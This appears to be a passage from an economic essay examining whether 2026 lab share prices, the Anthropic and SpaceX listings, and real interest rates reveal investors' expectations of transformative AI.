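A lab's staff know more than outsiders about its unreleased models. A researcher who expects transformative AI within three years, and expects the lab to profit from it, has a good reason to keep every share. In October 2025 OpenAI allowed its staff to sell a little over $10 billion of shares, and they sold $6.6 billion. This could reflect confidence, since they kept about a third of what they could have sold, or doubt, since they sold the rest.

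Judging by the valuations, OpenAI's shares were worth roughly twice as much by November 2026 as when staff sold them. Either the sellers did not foresee the rise, or they sold for reasons unrelated to their forecasts.

Employees have plenty of reasons to sell. Zheng and Wilkins mention weddings and home purchases. American staff can also owe tax when they receive shares or exercise options, before they have any cash from them. The strongest reason is probably diversification, since an employee's salary and savings both depend on the same company. Suppose an engineer has all their wealth in lab shares, which are equally likely to triple or to lose 80% of their value. The shares gain 60% on average. Someone who values each doubling of their wealth equally would still keep only about 38% of it in the shares and sell the rest.

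Expecting transformative AI can even be a reason to sell, since staff who fear extinction, or think money will matter less afterwards, may prefer to spend their money or give it away now. The lab chooses the dates and limits of a tender offer, so the timing of sales is not evidence of when staff learned something. Sales by the few researchers who had seen the next model would be more informative, but the reported totals combine them with everyone else's.

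### Whether these prices run ahead of the funding rounds

For a long time, secondary prices mostly matched the last funding round because there was too little trading to move them, according to *Power 20 Q1*, a report by the trading platform Augment. But between January and March 2026, Augment's price for OpenAI fell 22% while its price for Anthropic rose 59%. Caplight counted five sellers of OpenAI shares for each buyer that quarter (The Next Web, 2026). Holders couldn't find buyers for at least $600 million of OpenAI shares, while buyers had $2 billion ready to spend on Anthropic shares, according to Oninvest's *Investors lost interest in OpenAI shares on the secondary market*.

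The table compares each lab's latest round with the prices at which its existing shares later changed hands, including estimates from the *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Lab | Implied valuation | Latest round | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of March | OpenAI | $765bn | $852bn | -10% | Augment |
| 23 April | OpenAI | $880bn | $852bn | +3% | The Next Web |
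| Late April | Anthropic | about $1tn | $380bn | +163% | Pulse 2.0 |
| 30 June | OpenAI | $905bn | $852bn | +6% | PitchBook and NVCA |
| 30 June | Anthropic | $1,014bn | $965bn | +5% | PitchBook and NVCA |
| 10 July | OpenAI | $908bn | $852bn | +7% | Dina |
| 10 July | Anthropic | $1.2tn | $965bn | +24% | Dina |
| 3 September | Anthropic | $1.3–1.4tn | $965bn | +35% to +45% | Garfinkle |

The sources don't agree closely. Two estimates of Anthropic's value, made ten days apart, differ by almost a fifth. In April, Forge's price for OpenAI was 3% above the funding-round price, although a broker said that bids were often below it.

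OpenAI's secondary price mostly followed its last funding round. It stayed within about 10% of the March round until July, and gave little sign of the $1.25 trillion valuation that Deutscher reported in November, 38% above July's figure. A buyer who had relied on the weak demand in spring would have expected the next round to be flat or lower.

The brokers' price for Anthropic was more useful. In late April the official valuation was still $380 billion, but the brokers' price implied one close to the $965 billion that the company announced a month later. News of the new round may have helped traders, because Anthropic asked investors for bids in late April and word was spreading. Even so, the brokers' price was a much better guide to Anthropic's value that month than the official one.

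The price probably reflected sales growth. At February's ratio of price to sales, Anthropic would have been worth almost $1.3 trillion by May, so buyers could pay $1 trillion without changing their minds about transformative AI. Investors also sold shares in one lab to buy shares in the other, which looks like a judgement about which company was winning customers. If they had come to expect transformative AI sooner, they would have had reason to bid up both, unless they had also changed their minds about who would profit.

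## What the stock-market listings of 2026 showed about private prices

When a company lists on a stock exchange in an initial public offering (IPO), almost anyone can buy its shares, holders can sell without asking the company, and sceptics can sell the shares short. The public price is therefore a check on earlier private prices. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes it as the first company to go public whose only business is making frontier AI models. SpaceX, which owns a rival lab, had listed in June.

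### Anthropic's share price from May to December

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and by September the press was reporting a planned listing at $2 trillion. On 10 November the company offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, noted that this was far below $2 trillion. But demand was strong, and eight days later Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling 980 million shares at $83, above its range.

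The $83 price was still partly negotiated. The banks running a listing ask large investors how many shares they would buy and at what price, then choose a price, usually a low one, at which they are confident of selling everything. By the economist Jay Ritter's count, American listings since 1980 have risen by just under a fifth on their first day, on average.

Anthropic's first trade was at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The shares closed just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*). That is an ordinary first-day gain by Ritter's standard, but it was expensive on an offering this size. Including the extra shares the banks had an option to buy, the offering came to 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic,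 2026), so selling them at $97 would have raised about $16 billion more.

The price then fell to about $89 by 22 November, according to InTickers' *Anthropic, PBC (ANT) Stock Analysis*, and climbed to a record $123.18 during trading on 3 December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gives $119.68 as the closing price, but the article appeared three hours before the market closed, so $120 is approximate.

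### One share price, several valuations

News outlets valued the 10 November offer at between $1.0 trillion and $1.4 trillion. They all had the same price range, so most of the difference came from how many shares they counted.

In that day's filing, Anthropic expected to have 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the listing. Bot Mutiny multiplied this by $78 to get $1.02 trillion. But the count leaves out 1.77 billion shares that holders of options could buy and 1.07 billion that Anthropic had promised to staff as pay. Adding those makes 15.93 billion shares, worth $1.24 trillion. Also including other shares that Anthropic has committed to issue gives Nolan's $1.4 trillion.

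The final prospectus, dated 18 November, changed the share counts. Bercea's *Anthropic IPO* gives the new counts as 13.22 billion shares outstanding and about 18.14 billion with every commitment included. The number outstanding rose mostly because Anthropic sold 155 million more new shares than planned.

| Shares counted | Number | Value at $78 | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding after the listing | 13.1bn on 10 November, 13.2bn in the final prospectus | $1.0tn | $1.1tn |
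| Plus options and staff awards | 15.9bn on 10 November | $1.2tn | $1.3tn |
| Plus all other promised shares | 18.1bn in the final prospectus | $1.4tn | $1.5tn |

ABC News' *Anthropic seeks $70 to $78 a share in new IPO filing* (2026) gave a valuation of about $1.3 trillion, which matches the widest share count at the middle of the price range. On the first day of trading, Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed a price of $96, a market value of $1.27 trillion and only 7.58 billion shares. At that price, 7.58 billion shares would be worth $728 billion. The listed market value implies 13.2 billion shares, so the smaller count probably leaves out a class of shares.

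The widest share count is the right one to compare with a funding round, because the round's valuation also includes promised shares. This count slightly overstates what the company is worth, since people with options have to pay to use them. The narrow count can make a rise look like a fall. At $70, the bottom of the range, the 13.09 billion outstanding shares were worth $916 billion, less than May's $965 billion.

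Comparing prices per share avoids the problem. Forge Global lists the main price in May's round as $589.01, which implies about 1.64 billion shares. The listing added only about 1.3 billion new shares, too few to bring the total to 18 billion, so Anthropic must have split each old share into about ten. Adjusted for the split, May's investors paid about $59 per share, compared with $83 in November. Even the bottom of the price range was 19% above what they paid.

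| Date in 2026 | Price per share | Value of outstanding shares (13.2bn) | Value with all promised shares (18.1bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May, funding round | about $59 after the split | not comparable | $965bn on 16.4bn shares |
| 18 November, offer price | $83 | $1.10tn | $1.51tn |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $1.47tn | $2.02tn |
| 19 November, close | just over $97 | $1.28tn | $1.76tn |
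| About 22 November | $88.91 | $1.18tn | $1.61tn |
| 3 December | about $120 | $1.58tn | $2.17tn |

The headline valuation rose 56% between May and the offer, but the price per share rose only 41%. The rest of the increase came from additional shares, many of them sold for new cash.

### How well the private prices did

In early September, brokers' prices valued Anthropic at $1.3–1.4 trillion, or $79 to $85 a share using May's share count. The July price of $1.2 trillion works out to $73 a share. Anthropic's offer price was $83, so the September prices were within a few dollars of it more than two months ahead, even though the market had few trades, heavy fees and unreliable quotes.

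This success is less impressive than it looks, because the banks and investors who settled on the $83 offer price knew what the shares had been fetching privately. The public price has since ranged from $89 to $123. Brokers' September prices were almost exactly right about the offer price but about 30% too low for early December.

The listing settled one worry about private valuations, at least for Anthropic. Its May investors made a gain and didn't need their protections, whereas Square listed at a price 42% below what its last private investors had paid.

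Sales growth could explain that gain even if investors hadn't brought their timelines forward. Anthropic's run rate rose 72%, from $47 billion in May to about $81 billion at the end of October. Buyers at $83 a share paid about 19 times the run rate, compared with almost 21 times in May. At about $120 on 3 December, the multiple was 27 times October's run rate, which is harder to explain by sales alone unless sales had kept growing fast. By Peterson's method, the rise from $89 to $120, which took less than two weeks, added roughly $900 billion to the yearly revenue that Anthropic needs in ten years on the strict assumptions.

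The public price also comes from trading in a small part of the company. The 1.127 billion shares in the offering were about a twelfth of those outstanding, and most other holders signed lock-up agreements, which stop them from selling for a set time. According to Bercea's list of the releases in the final prospectus, staff could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, and holders can sell about 1.3 billion more in four stages between 15 December and 2 February. They can sell another 1.7 billion after the annual results, and up to 3 billion more by 17 May 2027.

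Until then, Miller's argument about missing pessimists applies in a weaker form. Sceptics can now bet against Anthropic, but they have to borrow from a small pool of shares, and many holders who might like to sell can't. Stan reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the week of the listing that demand for AI shares far exceeds supply. If that shortage is why Anthropic's share price is high, the price should fall as the locked-up shares become available for sale. If the price holds up through May 2027, it will be much better evidence of what investors think Anthropic is worth than the price in the first fortnight was.

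### SpaceX and the lab inside it

SpaceX's final prospectus of 12 June listed a $75 billion share sale at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. SpaceX launches rockets and sells satellite internet, and in February 2026 it took over xAI, the lab that makes the Grok chatbot. Bercea lists the AI business as a subsidiary called SpaceXAI. Press reports at the time of the takeover valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. The listing valuation was 41% above the combined $1.25 trillion, so here too public investors paid more than the private valuation implied.

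It's impossible to tell from the share price how much of the increase came from xAI. Investors were paying about $65 billion for the lab if they thought the rockets and satellites were worth $1.7 trillion, but about $765 billion if they thought those businesses were still worth $1 trillion.

xAI's income also comes from mixed sources. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported contract, found in SpaceX's filing, under which Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing power. According to Bercea, the contracts now run into 2029 and are worth up to $120.5 billion. News that Claude was taking customers from Grok could therefore raise SpaceX's share price. That makes the price a poor forecast of xAI's capabilities, and a worse one of AI in general.

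### OpenAI's price without a listing

OpenAI could have had a public price by now, but Altman told Fortune on 12 September that this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and the company negotiated with private investors instead. *An ill-advised moment to go public* (Dina, 2026) collects the press reports. The investors, who started the talks, offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion. OpenAI asked for $1.5 trillion, citing growing demand for its coding tool, Codex, and its newest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. One person familiar with the talks said the money could let OpenAI delay its listing by a quarter or two.

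So OpenAI's case for a higher price rested partly on capability, but its price still fell from $1.4 trillion in late September to $1.25 trillion in November. In between, the press reported the lower figure for its revenue, and technology shares fell sharply in the week that investors wired the first money. The reported reasons for the fall in price were sales and market sentiment, and nobody seems to have argued that the models had got worse.

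Within two weeks of OpenAI accepting a sixth less than it had wanted, Anthropic sold shares above its price range. As in the spring, investors judged the two labs differently, and a general change in expectations about AI would not easily explain the difference. The labs also had different bargaining positions. Anthropic could take bids from thousands of investors at once, while OpenAI was burning cash, had ruled out listing that year and was dealing with a few large funds.

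### What Anthropic told investors about capability

Anthropic told investors in its listing that AI could be transformative. On its website for the listing, it quoted its founders' belief that AI, if managed well, could "greatly increase economic growth rates" and bring cures for major diseases within reach. In the prospectus, it wrote that Claude had begun to make biological discoveries directly, including a molecular machine that might be useful for gene editing, and that AI might cure cancer and Alzheimer's disease (Turner 2026, *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*).

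The prospectus also covers AI that speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz reads this as the core of the business plan, because Anthropic argued that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to develop such AI. He also found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound as much like a normal business as possible.

Anthropic then strengthened its statement on this point in two amendments. Its safety policy sets a threshold at roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress, driven largely by AI that automates research. Anthropic wrote in the first amendment, on 2 November, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and in the second, on 10 November, that it had determined it had done so. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based the decision on the models it expects to build and on how fast it is progressing overall, not on the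 performance of its current models. The day before the second amendment, Anthropic had published its assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged that this model had not met the threshold, though it called the judgement uncertain.

A prospectus deserves more trust than an interview, because American law lets investors sue over false statements in it. But the same law encourages companies to list everything that might go wrong, and a forecast about unreleased models is hard to prove false. Anthropic warned that the speed-up "could also pose a considerable safety risk".

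Anthropic's spending commitments are better evidence that its managers believe what they wrote. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports computing commitments of $895.4 billion in the first amendment to the filing, and Bercea puts the total in the final prospectus at about $900.9 billion. That is eleven years of sales at October's pace. A company that expected its sales to level off soon would be reckless to commit to that much.

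It's much harder to tell whether the buyers believed it. Anthropic's shares weren't trading when it made either statement, so there is no price reaction to measure. The second statement also came in the same filing as the $70–78 range. Investors who had read that Anthropic expected its models to double the pace of progress paid less per dollar of sales than investors had in May, though anyone who believed transformative AI was imminent should have been willing to pay far more. The buyers may have thought the claim was exaggerated, or accepted it but doubted that shareholders would receive the gains, or already allowed for it in May. The falling market and Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter probably also lowered the multiple.

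### What else moved AI shares

If share prices tracked expectations of transformative AI, a credible announcement that it had arrived should move them. On 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches a capable person across most mental tasks. When markets reopened two days later after a holiday, CoreWeave rose 15%, the OpenAI investor SoftBank rose 2%, and Nvidia fell 2% (Roytburg 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Nvidia fell 0.3% when Huang said something similar in March.

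Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the companies most exposed to OpenAI rose because Astra had put OpenAI back in the lead for the first time in about a year. Traders often sell Nvidia shares to raise money to buy such stocks. Investors may also have ignored the declaration itself, because Huang sells the chips that trained Astra. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, a test that the September post didn't mention. CoreWeave's shares swing widely, so one day's rise is weak evidence for any explanation.

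The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that even AGI might not raise the price of these shares, because investors who feared a catastrophe could move their money into government bonds and gold. Halperin also thinks competition could make the labs more like the ride-hailing firms Uber and Lyft, which are much less profitable than Google or Apple.

Two months later, political news moved the same shares much further. After Democrats made large gains in the midterm elections on 3 November, investors feared stricter regulation, especially of data centres. The Nasdaq index fell 5.5% that week, and its companies lost nearly $2.5 trillion in market value in a single session, twice what OpenAI was worth. Nvidia fell more than 4% on 9 November, after its board opened an investigation into reports, which Beijing calls baseless, that Chinese intelligence had targeted Huang. US indexes were at a seven-month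 low on the day Anthropic listed.

The fall after the election could partly reflect longer expected timelines, because strict limits on data centres would slow AI down. But the limits would also make AI less profitable on any timeline, and the share price doesn't show how much of the fall came from each effect. The news about Huang had no obvious connection to what AI can do. When Huang returned to the company on 23 November, AI infrastructure shares surged while Anthropic's fell. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, suggested that investors were worried about Anthropic's governance and the supply of shares still to come.

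Anthropic's shares hit a record on 3 December, the clearest case of a rise alongside news about capability. EconoTimes reported that investors were weighing recent AI advances in attacking the cryptography now in use. US agencies said these advances posed no immediate and widespread threat. But a rise on the same day as the news doesn't show that the news caused it.

Changes in interest rates can also move AI share prices a lot, even when expectations about AI haven't changed. Investors compare shares with what they could earn safely on bonds, so when interest rates rise they demand a higher return from shares too. In Peterson's strict case for OpenAI, raising the discount rate from 15% to 16% while leaving future sales and profits unchanged cuts the company's value by 13%, from $852 billion to about $741 billion. Halperin points out that this makes AI share prices harder to interpret, because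 faster economic growth would itself tend to raise interest rates. Investors who became convinced that transformative AI was close could therefore expect much larger profits and still pay less for the shares.

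## The argument from real interest rates

Interest rates affect the price of every share, and they may also reflect what investors expect from AI. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates would be far higher if investors expected transformative AI within a few decades. At the time, the US government could borrow for 30 years at 1.6% a year above inflation. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

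The clearest measure of a real interest rate is the yield on TIPS, US government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. Someone who buys a 30-year TIPS at a yield of 1.6% and holds it to maturity gains 1.6% a year in buying power, whatever the inflation rate.

Saving means giving up some consumption now to have more later, so it appeals most to people who expect to need the money more later. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in ten years has little reason to save and might prefer to borrow, and someone who expects everyone to be dead by then has no reason to save. If many people want to save less, governments and companies have to offer higher real rates to attract lenders.

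### The formula behind the argument

Suppose a household can buy a bond today that pays one dollar, adjusted for inflation, in a year. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth $C^{-\gamma}$ to a household that consumes $C$, so richer households value it less. The most the household will pay for the bond is the value of a dollar next year compared with a dollar now, reduced for impatience and for the chance that nobody will be alive to spend it:

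$$B = e^{-\rho}\,e^{-\delta}\;E\left[\left(\frac{C_1}{C_0}\right)^{-\gamma}\right]$$

Here $C_0$ and $C_1$ are consumption this year and next, and *E* means the average over everything that might happen. If the growth of consumption follows a bell curve, that average equals $e^{-\gamma g + \frac{1}{2}\gamma^2\sigma^2}$. A bond with a yield of *r* costs $e^{-r}$, so taking logarithms of both sides gives

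$$r = \rho + \delta + \gamma g - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2\sigma^2$$

- *r* is the real interest rate.
- *ρ* is impatience, the yearly rate at which people discount the future just because it is later.
- *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction.
- *g* is the average growth rate of consumption per person.
- *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At 1, someone twice as rich values it half as much, and at 2, a quarter as much.
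- *σ* is the standard deviation of growth, a measure of how uncertain it is.

With *γ* at 1, *ρ* at 1%, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is about 3%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. Real rates never passed 5% in the data Chow and colleagues collected.

The chance of extinction is part of *δ*, so a 1% chance each year adds one percentage point to the real interest rate, just as an extra point of growth does when *γ* is 1. The argument therefore covers both good and catastrophic AI, and a high real rate couldn't show which of them investors expected.

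Some bad outcomes would lower rates. If investors expected AI to cause mass unemployment or a war that most people survived, they would expect to be poorer and would save more. Uncertainty also lowers rates, because people save more when they can't predict their income. In normal times this effect is tiny, taking 0.02 percentage points off the rate with *γ* at 1 and *σ* at 2%. With *γ* at 3 and *σ* at 10%, it would take off 4.5 points, so investors who found AI's effects very hard to predict could expect faster growth and still accept a lower yield.

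### Why bonds avoid some problems of lab shares

A 30-year TIPS pays the same inflation-adjusted sum in 2056 no matter who builds transformative AI, so a bond investor doesn't have to guess which lab will win, whether competition will destroy that lab's profits, or whether a government will tax them away.

Expecting either good AI or extinction also makes a bond worth less today. Good AI might raise a lab's share price and extinction would wipe it out, so an investor who came to think both were more likely might still pay the same price for a share. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, give a related reason for studying bonds. A share price moves when investors change their profit forecasts or their discount rate, whereas a safe bond's price moves only with the discount rate.

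Bonds mature on fixed dates, so their yields can also indicate when investors expect transformative AI. If investors expected it in about 2040, yields on bonds due before then would hardly change and yields on later bonds would rise. Sceptics can trade as easily as believers, because the market for US government bonds is among the largest in the world and traders can bet on falling prices.

Bond yields are an imperfect measure of expectations about AI because many other things move them, including government deficits, central banks and the age of the population. Chow and colleagues expected that growth of 30% would be so extreme that its effect would outweigh all of these. But that depends on how sure investors are that such growth is coming.

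### What a 10% chance does to a yield

Suppose growth is 2% now and investors know that it will jump to 30% in exactly ten years and stay there. With *γ* at 1 and *ρ* at 1%, lenders want 3% a year for the first ten years and 31% a year for the next twenty. The 30-year yield is the average rate over all thirty years, about 22%.

Investors are never certain whether growth will jump, so a bond's price is the average of its value with and without the jump, weighted by probability. If growth stays at 2%, a promise of $100 in 30 years is worth $40.66 today, a yield of 3%. If growth jumps, the promise is worth 15 cents, a yield of 22%, because by then people will be so rich that $100 will hardly matter to them. If investors think the jump has a 10% chance, the promise is worth 90% of $40.66 plus 10% of 15 cents, or $36.61, which is a yield of 3.35%. Averaging the two yields instead of the prices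 would wrongly give 4.9%.

| Chance of the jump | Price today of $100 in 30 years | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40.66 | 3.0% |
| 10% | $36.61 | 3.35% |
| 25% | $30.53 | 3.95% |
| 50% | $20.40 | 5.3% |
| 90% | $4.20 | 10.6% |
| 100% | $0.15 | 21.7% |

A 10% chance of a boom adds only 0.35 percentage points to the yield, and even a 50% chance adds only 2.3. A boom can at most make the bond worthless, so nearly all the price comes from the case in which nothing unusual happens. A 10% chance of extinction within the 30 years adds the same 0.35 points, for the same reason.

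The 30-year yield also barely depends on when the jump comes. A 10% chance of a jump in five years adds 0.35 points, and the same chance of a jump in twenty years adds 0.33. An analyst has to compare bonds of different maturities to estimate the date. A 10% chance of a jump in five years adds almost 0.8 points to the ten-year yield, over twice what it adds to the 30-year yield, while a jump in ten years adds nothing to the ten-year yield.

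The 1.6% yield of late 2022 was therefore good evidence that investors weren't confident of transformative AI by the 2030s, but it did little to show whether they gave it a 10% chance. Chow and colleagues did allow for uncertainty. They put a set of timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose median forecast in 2022 was 2040, into a standard growth model and found that rates should have been substantially higher. But that forecast gave transformative AI at least a 50% chance within 20 years, which is much higher than 10%.

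### How closely growth and real rates have moved together

The formula would be of little use if real rates did not respond to growth in practice, and earlier economists had found only a weak or even negative link between them. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) attributed this to poor measurement of real rates. Economists usually estimate real rates by subtracting expected inflation, often extrapolated from past inflation, from an ordinary bond yield.

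Chow and colleagues measured real interest rates using the yields on inflation-linked bonds where a country had them. Elsewhere they subtracted professional forecasters' predictions of inflation over the next ten years from nominal yields. They also subtracted an estimate of each government's default risk, then compared the results with forecasters' predictions of growth over the same ten years. The forecasts covered 89 countries.

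Real yields were about 0.6 percentage points higher for each extra point of forecast growth in the countries with inflation-linked bonds, and 0.2 points higher in the wider group. Chow and colleagues trusted changes over time more than levels, because their adjustments for default were rough. When growth forecasts rose by a point, real yields rose by between 0.2 and 1 point, and by 0.53 on average.

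Growth forecasts and real yields are therefore linked, but only loosely. Changes in the forecasts accounted for between 1% and 10% of the variation in changes in real yields. The average effect of 0.53 is also only about half that in the worked example. Taken literally, it means that a jump from 2% to 30% growth would raise short-term real rates by 15 points rather than 28. This difference matters less for long-term yields, because a future rate of 17% would also make a distant bond nearly worthless. A 10% chance of the jump would still add 0.33 points to the 30-year yield.

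Extrapolating to a 28-point jump in expected growth is a bigger problem. Chow and colleagues dropped cases where the growth forecast changed by more than half a point between surveys, to avoid outliers, though they report that keeping those cases did not change the direction of the results. Nobody has observed a rich country whose citizens expected 30% growth, so the claim about such a country rests on theory.

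The regressions also don't show that growth expectations cause higher rates, because something else could drive both. Chow and colleagues planned a test that used announcements of valuable patents as unexpected good news about growth, but they had not finished it by the November 2023 version. In their December 2024 revision, retitled *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, they again claimed that higher growth expectations cause higher rates, this time specifying long-term rates. Andrews and Farboodi describe a June 2026 version in which real rates also correlate with countries' later growth.

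There is hardly any direct evidence on how extinction risk affects saving and investment, because no economy has faced a known and changing risk of extinction. The best evidence comes from individuals whose own life expectancy changed. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there could expect to live longer, and they saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. People may respond differently to a risk that everyone will die, and a doctor's diagnosis is easier to believe than a forecast about AI.

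### Why real yields reached 3% in 2026

Real yields have risen a lot since 2022. Robertson (2026) reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that the 30-year US real yield was around 3% in mid-August 2026, near its highest in 18 years. Halperin told Roytburg in September that real rates had climbed three to four percentage points since 2021. Chinn (2026) showed in *Is It Real?* that most of the rise in ten-year yields between late February and late September 2026 came from real yields, not expected inflation.

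The rise in the real yield since 2021 does not show that investors have started to believe in transformative AI. The yield was about as high in 2008, when hardly anyone in the bond market was thinking about it. Yields in 2021 were also unusually low, partly because central banks were buying bonds on a huge scale, which they no longer do.

The investors and analysts Robertson interviewed put much of the blame on borrowing. Companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. The US government was on course to borrow $1.9 trillion, or about 6% of GDP. When borrowers sell more bonds, buyers can demand higher yields.

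If AI companies' borrowing pushed up yields, AI raised real rates, but this could have happened without anyone expecting transformative AI. A company that builds data centres to sell office software has to borrow just like one that expects to automate science. Halperin attributes some of the rise to this spending, which runs at about 2% of GDP a year.

In 2009 the economist Thomas Laubach found that each extra percentage point of GDP in the projected deficit raises long-term real rates by about 0.25 points. Data-centre spending of 2% of GDP would add roughly half a point if it competes for savings in the same way as government borrowing. That is a small part of a rise of three to four points.

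The economist Robin Brooks doubts that the AI build-out explains even that much and blames government debt. His *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026) uses the sell-off in AI shares after the November midterm elections as a test. If AI spending had been holding up long-term yields, the prospect of stricter rules on data centres should have lowered them. But the forward yield that investors expect on a ten-year bond starting in ten years' time did not fall.

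Brooks also looked at that Friday's monthly jobs report, which showed that employers had added 165,000 jobs when forecasters had expected 70,000. The two-year yield rose by 0.05 percentage points, slightly more than it usually does after a surprise of that size. Brooks took this as a sign that traders didn't think the economy depended on AI.

One week is a short test, and other news could have offset the effect of the sell-off. The test is also better suited to AI borrowing than to transformative AI. The forward yield covers roughly 2036 to 2046. Rules that delayed data centres by three years would cut borrowing in 2027, but an investor who expected explosive growth around 2035 would still expect most of it during that period. So the forward yield could have held steady because nobody was pricing in transformative AI, or because investors who were pricing it in didn't think the election had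 delayed it for long.

The case that deficits raised real interest rates is weaker than Brooks suggests, at least up to 2025. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied the natural rate, the short-term real rate that would hold once temporary shocks had passed. Their four estimates of it, taken from bond prices, had all risen by about a percentage point since their lows of 2020 or 2021. They listed 52 dates between 2020 and September 2025 with important news about US taxes, spending or elections, and added up the changes in each estimate during the three days around each date. These changes accounted for only about a fifth of the rise, even though the list was deliberately generous.

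Christensen and Rudebusch did the same for AI model releases. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around the releases, in line with Andrews and Farboodi's finding that yields tend to fall at those times. The days around meetings of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, explained none of the rise either, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle. Their method would miss investors who changed their minds gradually between the listed dates, and their data stop before the rise of 2026.

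### What people expect AI to do to growth

Another possible cause is that investors expect somewhat faster growth, but not explosive growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) reports a survey on this that Halperin helped run. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy research, 38 forecasters with very good records, and 401 members of the public.

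The median respondent in every group, including employees of AI companies, expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 and the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. That is only 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more growth than government agencies and private forecasters typically predict (2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run).

Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra point of growth raises real rates by about a point, so the survey's forecasts would add 0.5 to 0.8 points. At the cross-country average of 0.53 points per point of growth, they would add 0.3 to 0.4. Together with the half point for AI spending, that explains roughly one point of the three-to-four-point rise, and this total includes some double counting because the spending is part of the growth.

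Halperin thinks the bond market reflects the views of the general public, not those of people who discuss AI on X. Halperin told Roytburg that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic talk of growth of 5% or 10% or more, they are describing a world with real rates near 10%, which would outweigh every other influence. For the next five years, Halperin forecasts a boom "twice as fast and twice as hard" as the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, but not a singularity.

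A median can hide a minority who expect something extreme, and the worked example shows how little a minority view would move yields. The share of the 3% yield that could reflect such views depends on what the yield would be without any chance of transformative AI:

| 30-year real yield with no chance of transformative AI | Chance that would raise it to 3% |
|---|---|
| 3.0% | 0% |
| 2.5% | 14% |
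| 2.0% | 26% |
| 1.0% | 45% |

The chances in the table are for a jump to 30% growth in ten years, but extinction within the 30 years gives almost the same figures. Economists can't agree on the first column to within a percentage point, and the four estimates that Christensen and Rudebusch used differ by about that much at any given time. This is the joint-hypothesis problem again, since inferring a belief from the yield requires a model of what the yield would otherwise be. The yield does rule out investors being nearly certain of either outcome, unless the formula is wrong about how AI affects rates.

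### Models in which AI lowers safe rates

The formula treats the economy as one household that gets richer when the economy does. The economist Caleb Maresca dropped this assumption in a 2026 model and got the opposite result. In the model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, AI that can do most human work raises growth from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to almost zero and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

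Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI shifts wealth towards people who own shares and other risky investments. The people who set the price of safe bonds may not own many shares, and AI may make their work less valuable. In that case, they expect to consume less even as total consumption rises.

The formula gives the same answer when applied to those people alone. With *γ* at 1 and *ρ* at 1%, a worker who expects to consume 1% less each year will accept a real yield of 0%. Someone whose consumption grows 11% a year, as the economy's does, would want 12%. So the yield depends on which of them buys the bonds.

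Chow and colleagues argued in 2023 that inequality mattered less than people supposed. Asset prices roughly reflect the views of investors weighted by their wealth, so even if only an elite got rich, its unwillingness to save would dominate the market. They also argued that growth of 30% a year would be impossible without benefits across the whole economy.

The second reply doesn't answer Maresca, whose economy grows by 11%. That is transformative by any reasonable standard, but it could leave many workers worse off. The first reply is stronger. Shareholders who expected to become much richer would have little reason to hold bonds that pay nothing and could sell them to worried workers, which would push the yield back up. But if AI also made their shares much riskier, as the 20% premium implies, they might want safe bonds too. The dispute depends on how much of the bond market belongs to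 people who expect AI to make them poorer, which nobody has measured.

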